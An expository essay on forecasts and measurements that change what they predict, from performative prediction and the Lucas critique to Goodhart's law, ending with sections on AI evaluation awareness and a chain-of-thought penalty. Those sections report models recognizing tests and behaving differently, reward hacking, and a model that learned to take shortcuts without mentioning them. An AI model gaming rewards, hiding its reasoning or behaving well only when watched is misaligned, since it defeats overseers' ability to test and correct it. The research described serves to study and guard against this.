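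Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is making a correct private prediction, one that the forecaster keeps secret. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their result requires the forecaster to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

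Simon's argument also drew philosophical criticism, including *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), presented as a refutation. One objection to the proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so R cannot be strictly continuous. This makes little difference in a large electorate, because a forecast that misses by a few votes is still good.

There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose 5% of a bank's depositors withdraw their money on a normal day, but all of them do if they expect more than 40% to withdraw. Forecasts of 5% and 100% will then both be correct, but the second will cause a bank run, so a forecaster's accuracy does not show that it was harmless.

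Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If many of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If all are trackers who believe the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement determines what they do.

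### When the reaction jumps

If the outcome doesn't vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose 80 cars a minute use a road when the forecast is below 50, but when it is 50 or more, most drivers take the train and only 20 cars a minute remain. Any forecast below 50 is then too low, and any forecast of 50 or more is too high. A forecaster who publishes yesterday's traffic as today's forecast will see traffic alternate between 80 and 20 cars a minute forever.

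The depositors' reaction also jumps, but upwards, so there is a correct forecast on each side of the jump. No forecast is correct for the drivers, because their reaction jumps downwards past the only point where the forecast could have matched the outcome.

Such jumps are common wherever people act on thresholds. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed cut-off. A tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets help, and so can change the student's outcome a lot.

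Perdomo showed that randomizing the forecast avoids the problem. If the road forecaster tosses a coin each morning to publish either 49.9 or 50, the average forecast and the average traffic are both about 50. The theorem covers any reaction, however abrupt, as long as outcomes are bounded and the forecast affects only the outcome, not the facts used to make the forecast. A forecast of heart disease, for example, may change a patient's future health but not the patient's age or past smoking.

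To find such a forecast, Perdomo starts with an existing type of algorithm whose errors average out even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and then forecasts each new case with a saved rule picked at random. The remaining average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The errors can also average out within many chosen groups of people, not just overall.

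This result answers Morgenstern in principle, but being right on average is a modest achievement. The randomized road forecast is still wrong by about 30 cars a minute every day.

### Correcting a forecast again and again

Forecasters rarely know how people will react. They usually publish a forecast, see what happens and correct it. Suppose the drivers now react gradually:

road use = 80 − 0.5 × forecast

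Suppose the number of cars using a road each minute is 80 minus half the forecast, and each day's forecast is the previous day's traffic. There is no forecast on the first day, so 80 cars a minute use the road. The second day's forecast of 80 keeps half the drivers away, leaving 40. The next three forecasts are 40, 60 and 50, and they lead to traffic of 60, 50 and 55. Forecast and traffic both settle at about 53.3, the solution of x = 80 − 0.5x. Each forecast error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction.

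If drivers react more strongly, so that road use = 80 − 1.2 × forecast, a forecast of about 36.4 would still be correct. But repeated correction now moves the forecast away from that value. A forecast of 40 brings 32 cars, 32 brings 41.6, 41.6 brings 30.1 and 30.1 brings 43.9. Each error is 1.2 times as large as the last. After about a dozen corrections the forecast is so high that nobody drives, and road use then alternates between 0 and 80 cars a minute.

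Smaller corrections solve the problem in this case. If the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast to the observed traffic, the forecast goes from 40 to 36 and then to 36.4. The forecaster doesn't need to know the exact slope, only that the full correction overshoots.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning systems that help make decisions face the same problem. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such cases. When a model's predictions change the data, its accuracy drifts, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on fresh data. Retraining is the forecaster's daily correction on a larger scale, and the theory gives conditions under which it converges.

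Write θ for the settings of the model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The data have sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

W₁ is the "earth mover's distance" between two distributions. If the distributions were piles of earth, it would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it is moved. A small ε means that similar models produce similar data. In the road example, changing the forecast by 10 changes the traffic by 5, so ε is 0.5.

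Convergence also depends on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss as the model changes, and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single number, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. This is why the corrections settled with a slope of −0.5 and diverged with −1.2. The condition cannot be relaxed in general, because for any ε ≥ γ/β there are cases in which retraining never converges.

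A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is scored on the data it would produce. The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). A forecast of 75% is stable, since heads then comes up 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is too high, since it raises the chance of heads to only 76.7%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable.

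The gap is small when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most a constant times ε if the loss curves enough and does not change too fast with the data. When reactions are strong or abrupt, the gap can be as large as possible. Perdomo (2025) describes an event whose true chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who mixes 50% with a slightly higher number is right on average and passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. But the squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss and close to the worst available. A forecast of 0% would reduce the event's chance to 1% and the squared error to 0.01.

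Developers often aim for stability anyway. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that they usually want the optimum, but a stable model is easier to find and certify, and ordinary retraining is often enough to reach one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts methods by which of the two they pursue. Some methods for stability slow down retraining, as the road forecaster did by moving halfway. Methods for optimality have the harder task of estimating how the data would change under a different model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that most earlier convergence results assume gradual reactions, although jumps are common in practice.

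The difference between stable and optimal forecasts also matters for the honesty of AI forecasters. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, assuming that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is proper, but in the coin example it rewards a forecaster for reporting 83.3% while believing 76.7%. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses this incentive in AI systems that only answer questions. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider training that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. Such training leads to forecasts that match the system's beliefs, but gives up whatever the optimum would have gained.

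### The Lucas critique

Economists met the problem of reactions in the 1970s, when governments were using large statistical models to choose their policies. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these models could not show what a new policy would do. Their equations summarize how people behave, and people choose their behaviour partly by what they expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes the equations. In Lucas's formulation, with the symbols slightly changed,

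$$y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t,\; x_t,\; b(\lambda),\; e_t\big),$$

where y is the state of the economy, x the government's action, e a random shock, λ the government's policy rule and b the habits of response that people adopt under that rule. The models of the time treated b as a fixed set of numbers. This is the failure described earlier for embedded overseers, in which the policy itself becomes one of the arguments of f.

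Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose that output exceeds its trend by half a percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and that inflation has averaged 2% for years. Years with 4% inflation then have output 1% above trend. A government that trusts this pattern might aim for 6% inflation, hoping to keep output 2% above trend permanently. Once people expect 6%, output returns to its trend, but inflation stays at 6%.

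The strength of the response can also change. If the general price level becomes more erratic, sellers learn to attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less to the rise. A government's surprises therefore have less effect when they are frequent.

The models' short-term forecasts were good, and Lucas thought they would improve. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors, which works well while behaviour changes slowly. But a model that forecasts well under the present policy may be unreliable for predicting the effects of a different one. Lucas concluded that economists can predict the effects of a policy only if it is a stable rule that the public knows and understands, because only then do economists have some idea of what people expect.

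This problem differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that lose their value once they become targets. In the inflation example, the government can measure inflation perfectly and still be wrong about output.

### Houses on a flood plain

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that a government could not use control theory even if it had a correct model, a case Lucas's critique had left open. They assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that the government knows exactly what effects its actions will have and when. Even then, a government that always takes the best action in the current situation may end up with a worse result than one that must follow a fixed rule.

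In one of their examples, society would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, protecting them is worth the cost. Suppose protected houses are worth 30, a levee costs 50, and a flood that hits unprotected houses leaves society 80 worse off than if nobody had built.

| | Government builds a levee | Government builds no levee |
|---|---|---|
| People build houses | 30 − 50 = −20 | −80 |
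| People build no houses | −50 | 0 |

If the houses are there, the government does better by building the levee, since −20 is better than −80. Builders know this, and they get houses worth 30 while taxpayers pay for the levee, so they build and society ends up at −20. If builders were sure that no levee would come, they would not build, and society would end up at 0. The government may announce that it will never build a levee, but nobody has a reason to believe it.

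The government makes no mistake at any point. The trouble comes from the order of events, which Kydland and Prescott analyzed with two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ what the government does, and S the value of the result to society. People in the first period look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂. The best plan satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

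The last term is the effect of the second-period policy on what people did earlier in anticipation of it. A government that chooses afresh in the second period leaves this term out, because those decisions have already been made. In the flood-plain case, the government counts the damage that a levee prevents but not the houses that people built because they expected a levee. Control theory leaves out the same term because it assumes that nothing in the system anticipates the policy.

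Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if the planner will later want to abandon it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that this problem can arise without conflicting interests, even in a society of identical households. Suppose 100 identical households are each deciding whether to build one house, and they share the cost of any levee equally. If all of them build, each gains 0.3 from its house and pays 0.5 in tax for the levee, a net loss of 0.2. A household that alone refused to build would still pay the tax and lose 0.5.

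In this version, whether a household builds also depends on what it expects other households to do. A levee for a single house would never be worth 50, so a household that expected to be alone on the plain would not build. With these numbers, the government would protect the houses only if there were at least 46. Builders are therefore trackers, like depositors in a bank run, and a forecast that the plain will fill up with houses could be self-fulfilling.

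Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to several other policies. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would invent less, so governments grant patents. A central bank would be tempted to reduce unemployment through surprise inflation, but people expect this, so prices rise without any fall in unemployment. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* adds bank regulation, where a government that is bound to rescue failing banks gives them a reason to take risks.

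They also simulated a government that estimates how firms invest, then chooses the best investment tax credit assuming firms will not change their behaviour. When firms do change it, the government estimates again. This is the same procedure the road forecaster used, and it had the same two outcomes. Usually the process converged, but to a policy that was worse than a simple alternative rule. In one run, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance then deteriorated, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the tax credit unchanged. In another run, each revision caused larger swings than the last, and the process never settled.

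A government can reach a fixed point, where its policy is the best response to people's behaviour and their behaviour is the best response to its policy, and still be far from the best result. A stable model differs from an optimal one in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people adapt to a classifier, such as a bank's credit score, the optimal model is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the best choice for a player who moves first and lets the others respond. That player gains an advantage from moving first only if it cannot move again afterwards.

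### Binding rules and their price

Kydland and Prescott proposed binding the government in advance. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them. They also suggested that changes to the rules of monetary and fiscal policy take effect only two years after Congress passes them, perhaps with an exception for emergencies. On the flood plain, either a ban on building or a law that made levees there impossible would work.

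The economist Stanley Fischer noted in 1988 that the case for rules had seemed weak until 1977, because a government free to choose could always follow a good rule voluntarily. That year, Kydland and Prescott showed that such a government could not make people believe it would keep following the rule when breaking it became attractive.

A binding rule does harm when events turn out differently from what its makers expected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that houses stand on the flood plain for reasons unrelated to any hope of a levee, such as a river that has changed course. A strict ban on levees then causes an average loss to society of 8 (a tenth of 80), which is still better than the certain loss of 20 when the government is free to choose. If the chance were above 25%, the ban would be worse than having no rule.

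A more detailed rule can reduce the loss. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that fix in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. A law that allowed levees only for houses built before a certain date, or before the river moved, would lower the average loss from 8 to 2. But lawmakers have to foresee the circumstances, and people may try to qualify for each exception. If the law allows levees in an emergency, builders may expect the government to declare an emergency when the water rises.

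Lucas's defence of rules was more limited. He accepted that, in theory, a person or group free to set policy without a rule might do better than any rule. But he argued that nobody could establish this in advance from evidence, because economists can only compare the effects of policies that follow some rule.

### Planning with the reactions included

Kydland and Prescott overstated one conclusion, that there is "no way" to apply control theory to economic planning when people anticipate policy correctly. Their argument rules out control theory for a planner who treats people as part of nature, but a planner can still use it by modeling people's reactions and choosing among rules instead of single actions. Such a planner compares "always protect houses" with "never protect houses", works out who would build under each, and picks the second.

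Economists soon developed ways to account for people's reactions when evaluating policies. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a method for simulating policies in existing models while letting people's expectations adjust to each policy, and applies it to different rates of money supply growth. Kydland and Prescott recommended using economic theory to compare rules in this way.

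This restores a form of control, but one that is harder to achieve. The planner needs to know how people would react to untried policies and has to be able to keep to the chosen rule. The calculation may also be very difficult. In a later chapter, Kydland and Prescott wrote that computing the best tax policy under uncertainty was beyond the methods of the time.

Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses how the approach is open to Lucas's own objection, because it treats citizens as responding to incentives but the government's rule as something an economist can set at will. Governments have incentives too, so a complete model would also explain their choice of policy. Grossman argues that modelling policy as a choice can improve forecasts. But this leaves less room for advice, because an adviser who recommends a rule has to explain why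 this government would adopt it and keep it.

### How large the effect is in practice

Lucas's argument is hard to fault, but it does not show how much people change their behaviour when policy changes. His own estimates suggested that the change could be large. An earlier study of the American investment tax credit assumed the credit was permanent. If firms instead expect a credit to come and go, they hurry to invest while it lasts, and Lucas calculated that its effect could be several times greater than the study implied.

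Later tests gave mixed results. Keynesian economists looked for shifts in behaviour after policy changes and disputed that such shifts explained the rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Using simulated data, Jesper Lindé (2001) found that the critique could matter a good deal even when a standard statistical test failed to detect it, so a negative test result is weak evidence against the critique. However, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2002) found that several popular models with forward-looking households and firms, the kind meant to withstand the critique, implied patterns that the data contradicted.

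The size of the effect probably depends on whether people notice a policy and can gain by adjusting to it early. A temporary income-tax surcharge meets both conditions. Households that know it will end have little reason to cut their spending, so a model estimated from permanent changes in income mispredicts their spending immediately, as Lucas observed. A small change in a central bank's interest rate, within the range people are used to, gives them much less reason to change how they form expectations.

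## Measurements that change what is measured

People adjust to measurements as well as to policies, as firms do when a regulator ranks them by the accidents they report. This happens in three main ways. People who know that someone is watching may behave differently while the watching lasts. A classification may change how people see themselves, until they no longer match the experts' original description. And if a measure decides who gets money or promotion, people have a reason to raise it by whatever means is easiest. These effects need different remedies. For example, hiding the observer can stop people from performing for an audience, but it doesn't undo the effect of a diagnosis that a patient has already heard.

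### Being watched

The standard example of people changing under observation is the *Hawthorne effect*, named after the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago where Western Electric made telephone equipment. In 1924 researchers began to vary the lighting there to find out whether brighter light raised output. In the usual account, output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer, so the workers must have been responding to the attention rather than the light.

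For decades nobody formally analysed the lighting data, and scholars thought the records had been destroyed. The economists Levitt and List eventually found them and concluded, in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), that the remarkable patterns in existing accounts were "entirely fictional".

Part of the legend seems to come from the day on which the researchers changed the lights. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) explains that they did this on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured the effect on Mondays. But workers produced more on Mondays than on other days even when nobody was studying them. Suppose a team makes 100 parts every Saturday and 103 every Monday. A researcher who brightens the lights one Sunday will see output rise by 3 parts, and will see the same rise after dimming them the next Sunday. The researcher would have to compare these weekends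 with ones when the lights stayed the same to see that neither change had any effect.

Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect, though they call the evidence weak. In a working-paper passage quoted in Organizations and Markets' *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009), they report that output tended to be higher while experiments were under way than when there were none. Output also responded more to changes in light that the experimenters made than to natural ones, whereas workers who cared only about brightness should have responded about equally to both.

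Izawa (2011) objects that their reanalysis glossed over critical details of the lighting experiments, and points out that earlier statistical studies had all examined a different Hawthorne experiment, the relay assembly test room. In that experiment, which began in 1927, five women assembled telephone relays in a separate room while researchers varied their hours and rest breaks. Output rose by roughly 30%, but the company had also begun to pay the women by the output of their own small group, and the researchers replaced two of the five partway through. It is hard to tell how much of the rise, if any, came from being watched.

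None of this shows that observation has no effect. A 2009 post on a Harvard blog, *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, called *The Economist* misleading for suggesting so in a subtitle. Hospitals provide better evidence. Many send auditors to the wards to count how often staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) compared auditors' visits with records from electronic counters in a Canadian hospital's soap and gel dispensers. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight about 3.75 times an hour, and those out of sight about 1.48 times. Even if the auditors counted perfectly, their figures were a poor guide to how often staff cleaned their hands during the rest of the week, when no auditor was watching.

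### Classifications that people respond to

Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher of science, was interested in changes that persist after the observer has left. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), he argued that classifying people can change them, that they may then no longer fit the classification, and that experts then have to revise it, which can change people again. Philosophers call such categories *looping kinds* or, in Hacking's later term, *interactive kinds*.

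One of Hacking's main cases was multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to have several distinct selves. His *Making Up People* (2006) describes how a few psychiatrists revived this largely forgotten diagnosis around 1970. It attracted a lot of publicity, and more and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to expect this many, so therapists tried to draw out still more. Psychiatrists also settled on forgotten childhood sexual abuse as the cause, and patients who learned of the theory came up with memories that fitted it.

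Someone in vague distress who is offered an explanation, a treatment and the company of others with the same condition may come to understand their own experience in those terms. The psychiatrist then sees a patient who confirms the theory, even if nobody has lied.

The rise in diagnoses is weak evidence by itself, since doctors who learn to recognize a condition will find more of it. Some clinicians think multiple personality, which American psychiatrists renamed dissociative identity disorder in 1994, is a real response to trauma that their predecessors missed. The growth from two or three personalities to 17 is harder to explain that way, although a therapist who keeps asking about further personalities may hear about ones that earlier therapists didn't ask about.

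Hacking thought that looping set kinds of people apart from the kinds that physicists and chemists study, because a quark is unaffected by what anyone calls it. Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2010) argued in *Interactive Kinds* that such feedback also occurs outside the human world. For example, once a kennel club has described how a breed should look, breeders select for those features, the dogs change, and the club may later revise its description. Hacking could answer that looping in the strict sense requires awareness of being classified, which dogs lack. But that distinction matters little to someone who has to keep the category up to date, because its members change either way.

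Awareness of a label may not be limited to people. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which Google's model of that name reasoned against a form of cheating on the grounds that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The label clearly entered the model's reasoning, though one passage cannot show that it changed what the model did.

Looping also varies in strength. Jonathan Tsou (2007), in *Hacking on the Looping Effects of Psychiatric Classifications*, uses schizophrenia and depression to dispute Hacking's claim that the human sciences study "moving targets". Patients may well act differently once they know their diagnosis, but if a stable biological regularity underlies the disorder, as Tsou argues, the disorder can change only so much. Multiple personality may be an extreme case of looping, because therapists and patients had so little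 to keep its description stable.

### When a measure carries a reward

Unlike the patients, who were not paid for having more personalities, people whose reward depends on a measure have a motive to change it, whatever they think of themselves. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, gave the best-known statement of this problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). He proposed, half in jest, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

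The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the amount of money in the British economy to incomes and interest rates. It had held through the 1960s, and in 1971 the authorities started to rely on it, expecting higher interest rates to slow the growth of money. Reforms that year also freed the banks to compete, and they bid for large deposits by offering higher interest. Because those deposits counted as money, the money supply grew much faster over the next two years than the old equations implied.

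Most people know *Goodhart's law* as the claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way in a 1997 article about British universities. Goodhart's original wording covers any pattern that a policymaker relies on, not just measures, so it overlaps with Lucas's critique of economic models.

Rewarding high scores on a measure can stop it from tracking its goal. Suppose an hour of ordinary teaching adds 1 point to a class's knowledge and 1 point to its test score, while an hour of drilling likely questions adds 2 points to the score and nothing to knowledge. Teachers with no stake in the test have no reason to drill, so the score tracks knowledge exactly. If the state then pays schools for high scores and a teacher moves 10 hours from teaching to drilling, the score rises by 10 points and knowledge falls by 10.

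In the 1990s Kentucky introduced a new school test, with cash awards for schools whose results improved enough and sanctions for schools whose results fell. Samples of Kentucky pupils also took a national test that had no consequences for their schools. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared results on the two tests in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the top quarter. Reading scores on the national test did not improve. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains were about four times as large on the state test.

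Low effort on the national test, which didn't count for pupils, could hide a real improvement only if they tried even less in 1994 than in 1992, since otherwise it would lower the scores in both years. Differences in content are a better explanation for the gap, because the state test may have covered things that Kentucky's teachers taught well and the national test left out. But the state had modelled its test partly on the national one, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the improvement in mathematics was real, which shows that a rewarded measure can keep some of its value.

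### Tests that a model recognizes

AI developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. They face the same difficulty as the hospital auditor if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the predecessor was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without writing anything about it. Thezvi also concludes from the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that the model is much better at recognizing tests than earlier Gemini models.

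An OpenAI study of the same month counted how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). On one test, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In samples of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. The models could therefore distinguish this test from real work fairly well, though they raised many false alarms.

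Counting written suspicions will miss a model that recognizes a test and doesn't mention it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains a method Anthropic developed to look for this unwritten recognition. One program translates a model's internal activity, long lists of numbers, into ordinary English. Another rebuilds the numbers from the English, and the researchers train the two together until the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals. The method found signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the 16, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned a test.

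Recognition matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. Suppose, to take a bad case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at a rate m otherwise. If it suspects a test in a share a of evaluations and a share d of real tasks, then

$$\text{failures in tests} = (1-a)\,m, \qquad \text{failures in use} = (1-d)\,m.$$

If a is 80% and d is 10%, a 1% failure rate in testing means that m is 5% and that the model fails in 4.5% of real tasks. Differences in a also distort comparisons between models. If a newer model has the same m as an older one but a rises from 60% to 80%, its failure rate in tests drops from 2% to 1%, so it looks twice as safe although nothing that matters to users has changed. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like its predecessor on most alignment evaluations. If the newer model recognizes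 tests more often, similar scores could conceal some decline.

Researchers have run experiments that partly answer whether real models behave like the one in this example. In an earlier study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, edited models' written reasoning. The Decoder reports that the models took more covert actions when the researchers removed passages about being tested, and fewer when they added such passages. Some of the models' good behaviour in tests therefore depended on believing they were being tested. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which training produced models that behaved safely in test situations and unsafely elsewhere.

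A model may also behave worse when it recognizes a test. The newsletter onexerxes quotes a finding that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that a test environment was contrived. In that case the test would make the model look worse than it is in use. So a developer who knows only that a model recognizes tests knows that its scores may be wrong, but not whether they are too high or too low. OpenAI acknowledged some of this in September, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

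### A penalty on written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble that the answer might not reveal, so they may be tempted to train the model not to write anything troubling there.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized *reward hacking*, which means earning credit for a task through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. By mistake, the penalty also covered the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

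The longer account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who had only searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that the penalty worked.

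Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it earns 0.5, which is less than honest work earns, as the designers intended, but taking it without mentioning it earns the full 1 point. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it would favor the unmentioned shortcut even if the model had no intention of hiding anything.

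In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a single small run, separate from any model Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

A channel that stays informative while an overseer uses it only for observation may become less informative once the overseer also uses it for correction. A thermostat avoids this problem because the room it controls cannot change the thermometer's reading without changing its temperature. The risk arises when the thing being measured can change the reading more easily than it can change what the reading stands for. Kentucky's schools could change the reading by drilling students, and Google's model could do so by leaving out a few sentences. In the notation of the feedback loop, the correction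 was supposed to change the state x but instead changed h, the function that turns the state into a measurement.

### Measurements that keep some independence

Measurement can still be useful to an overseer despite these distortions. The studies that exposed them used other measurements that the distortions had not affected. Hospital staff changed their behavior for the auditor but not for the counters in the dispensers. Kentucky's schools had no reason to prepare pupils for the national test, so that test could show how much of the improvement in the state's scores was real. Google could tell that its model had gone quiet because it also examined the solutions.

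Hiding a measurement works until people discover it, and acting on the results may reveal it. If a hospital used the dispenser counters to discipline nurses, the nurses would soon learn about the counters, and they could save time by pressing a dispenser without washing their hands. The same problem probably applies to Anthropic's translations of internal activity. These can show that a model recognizes something it doesn't write about, but a developer who trained a model to produce harmless translations would repeat Google's accident, this time with the model's internal activity.

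In a passage of the safety report that thezvi quotes, Google says it avoids training against its chain-of-thought monitors or using their output as a training signal, and it counts this monitoring among its most effective techniques. It responds to what the monitors find mainly by fixing the training environments that allowed shortcuts. Once a loophole is gone, a model gains nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning. Some training pressure may still affect the chain of thought indirectly, which thezvi suggests is one possible reason such monitoring is getting harder.

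Varying a measurement makes it harder to prepare for. A school can drill for one test if it knows the format, but does better to teach the subject when there are many formats. In AI testing, variety also means using material closer to real work. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on its own staff's Codex traffic. Using such material should bring a closer to d in the earlier formula, and when the two are equal the test gives the right failure rate even if the model is sometimes suspicious.

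However, leaving a channel alone does not guarantee that it will be informative. In a 2025 Anthropic study described by Exame, researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. An unmentioned hint may still shape the reasoning in ways a reader can follow. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint still counted as faithful by other measures.

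Some training on the channel may even improve it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first taught a model to acknowledge when a cue in the question had influenced its answer. They then trained it on tasks with new kinds of cue, rewarding wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them. Afterwards, undetected reward hacks made up 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The model still exploited the cues in its answers, but it acknowledged their influence 94% of the time. Google's penalty had encouraged silence, whereas nothing in the later training here punished the model for admitting what it did.

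## How a system changes the people and tools that oversee it

A system can affect its overseers through something other than the measurements they take. An operator who only watches an automated plant gradually loses the skill to run it, and a reviewer stops looking closely at a machine that is usually right. If developers train a system to win people's approval, it may change what those people approve of. The hospital auditors who counted hand washing did not change in this way. They got misleading figures, but visiting the wards did not make them worse at counting.

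These changes happen at different speeds. Attention can lapse within half an hour, skill fades over months or years, and institutions usually change over decades. A supervisor who has just come in can see that a colleague has stopped paying attention, but a twenty-year decline is harder to see because there may be nobody left who remembers how well earlier staff did the work.

### Skills that fade without practice

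*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Emergencies demand more skill than ordinary running, but physical skills deteriorate without use, and an expert who has only watched for a few years may handle the controls like a novice. When the output swings, such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether the cause is the fault or a clumsy correction.

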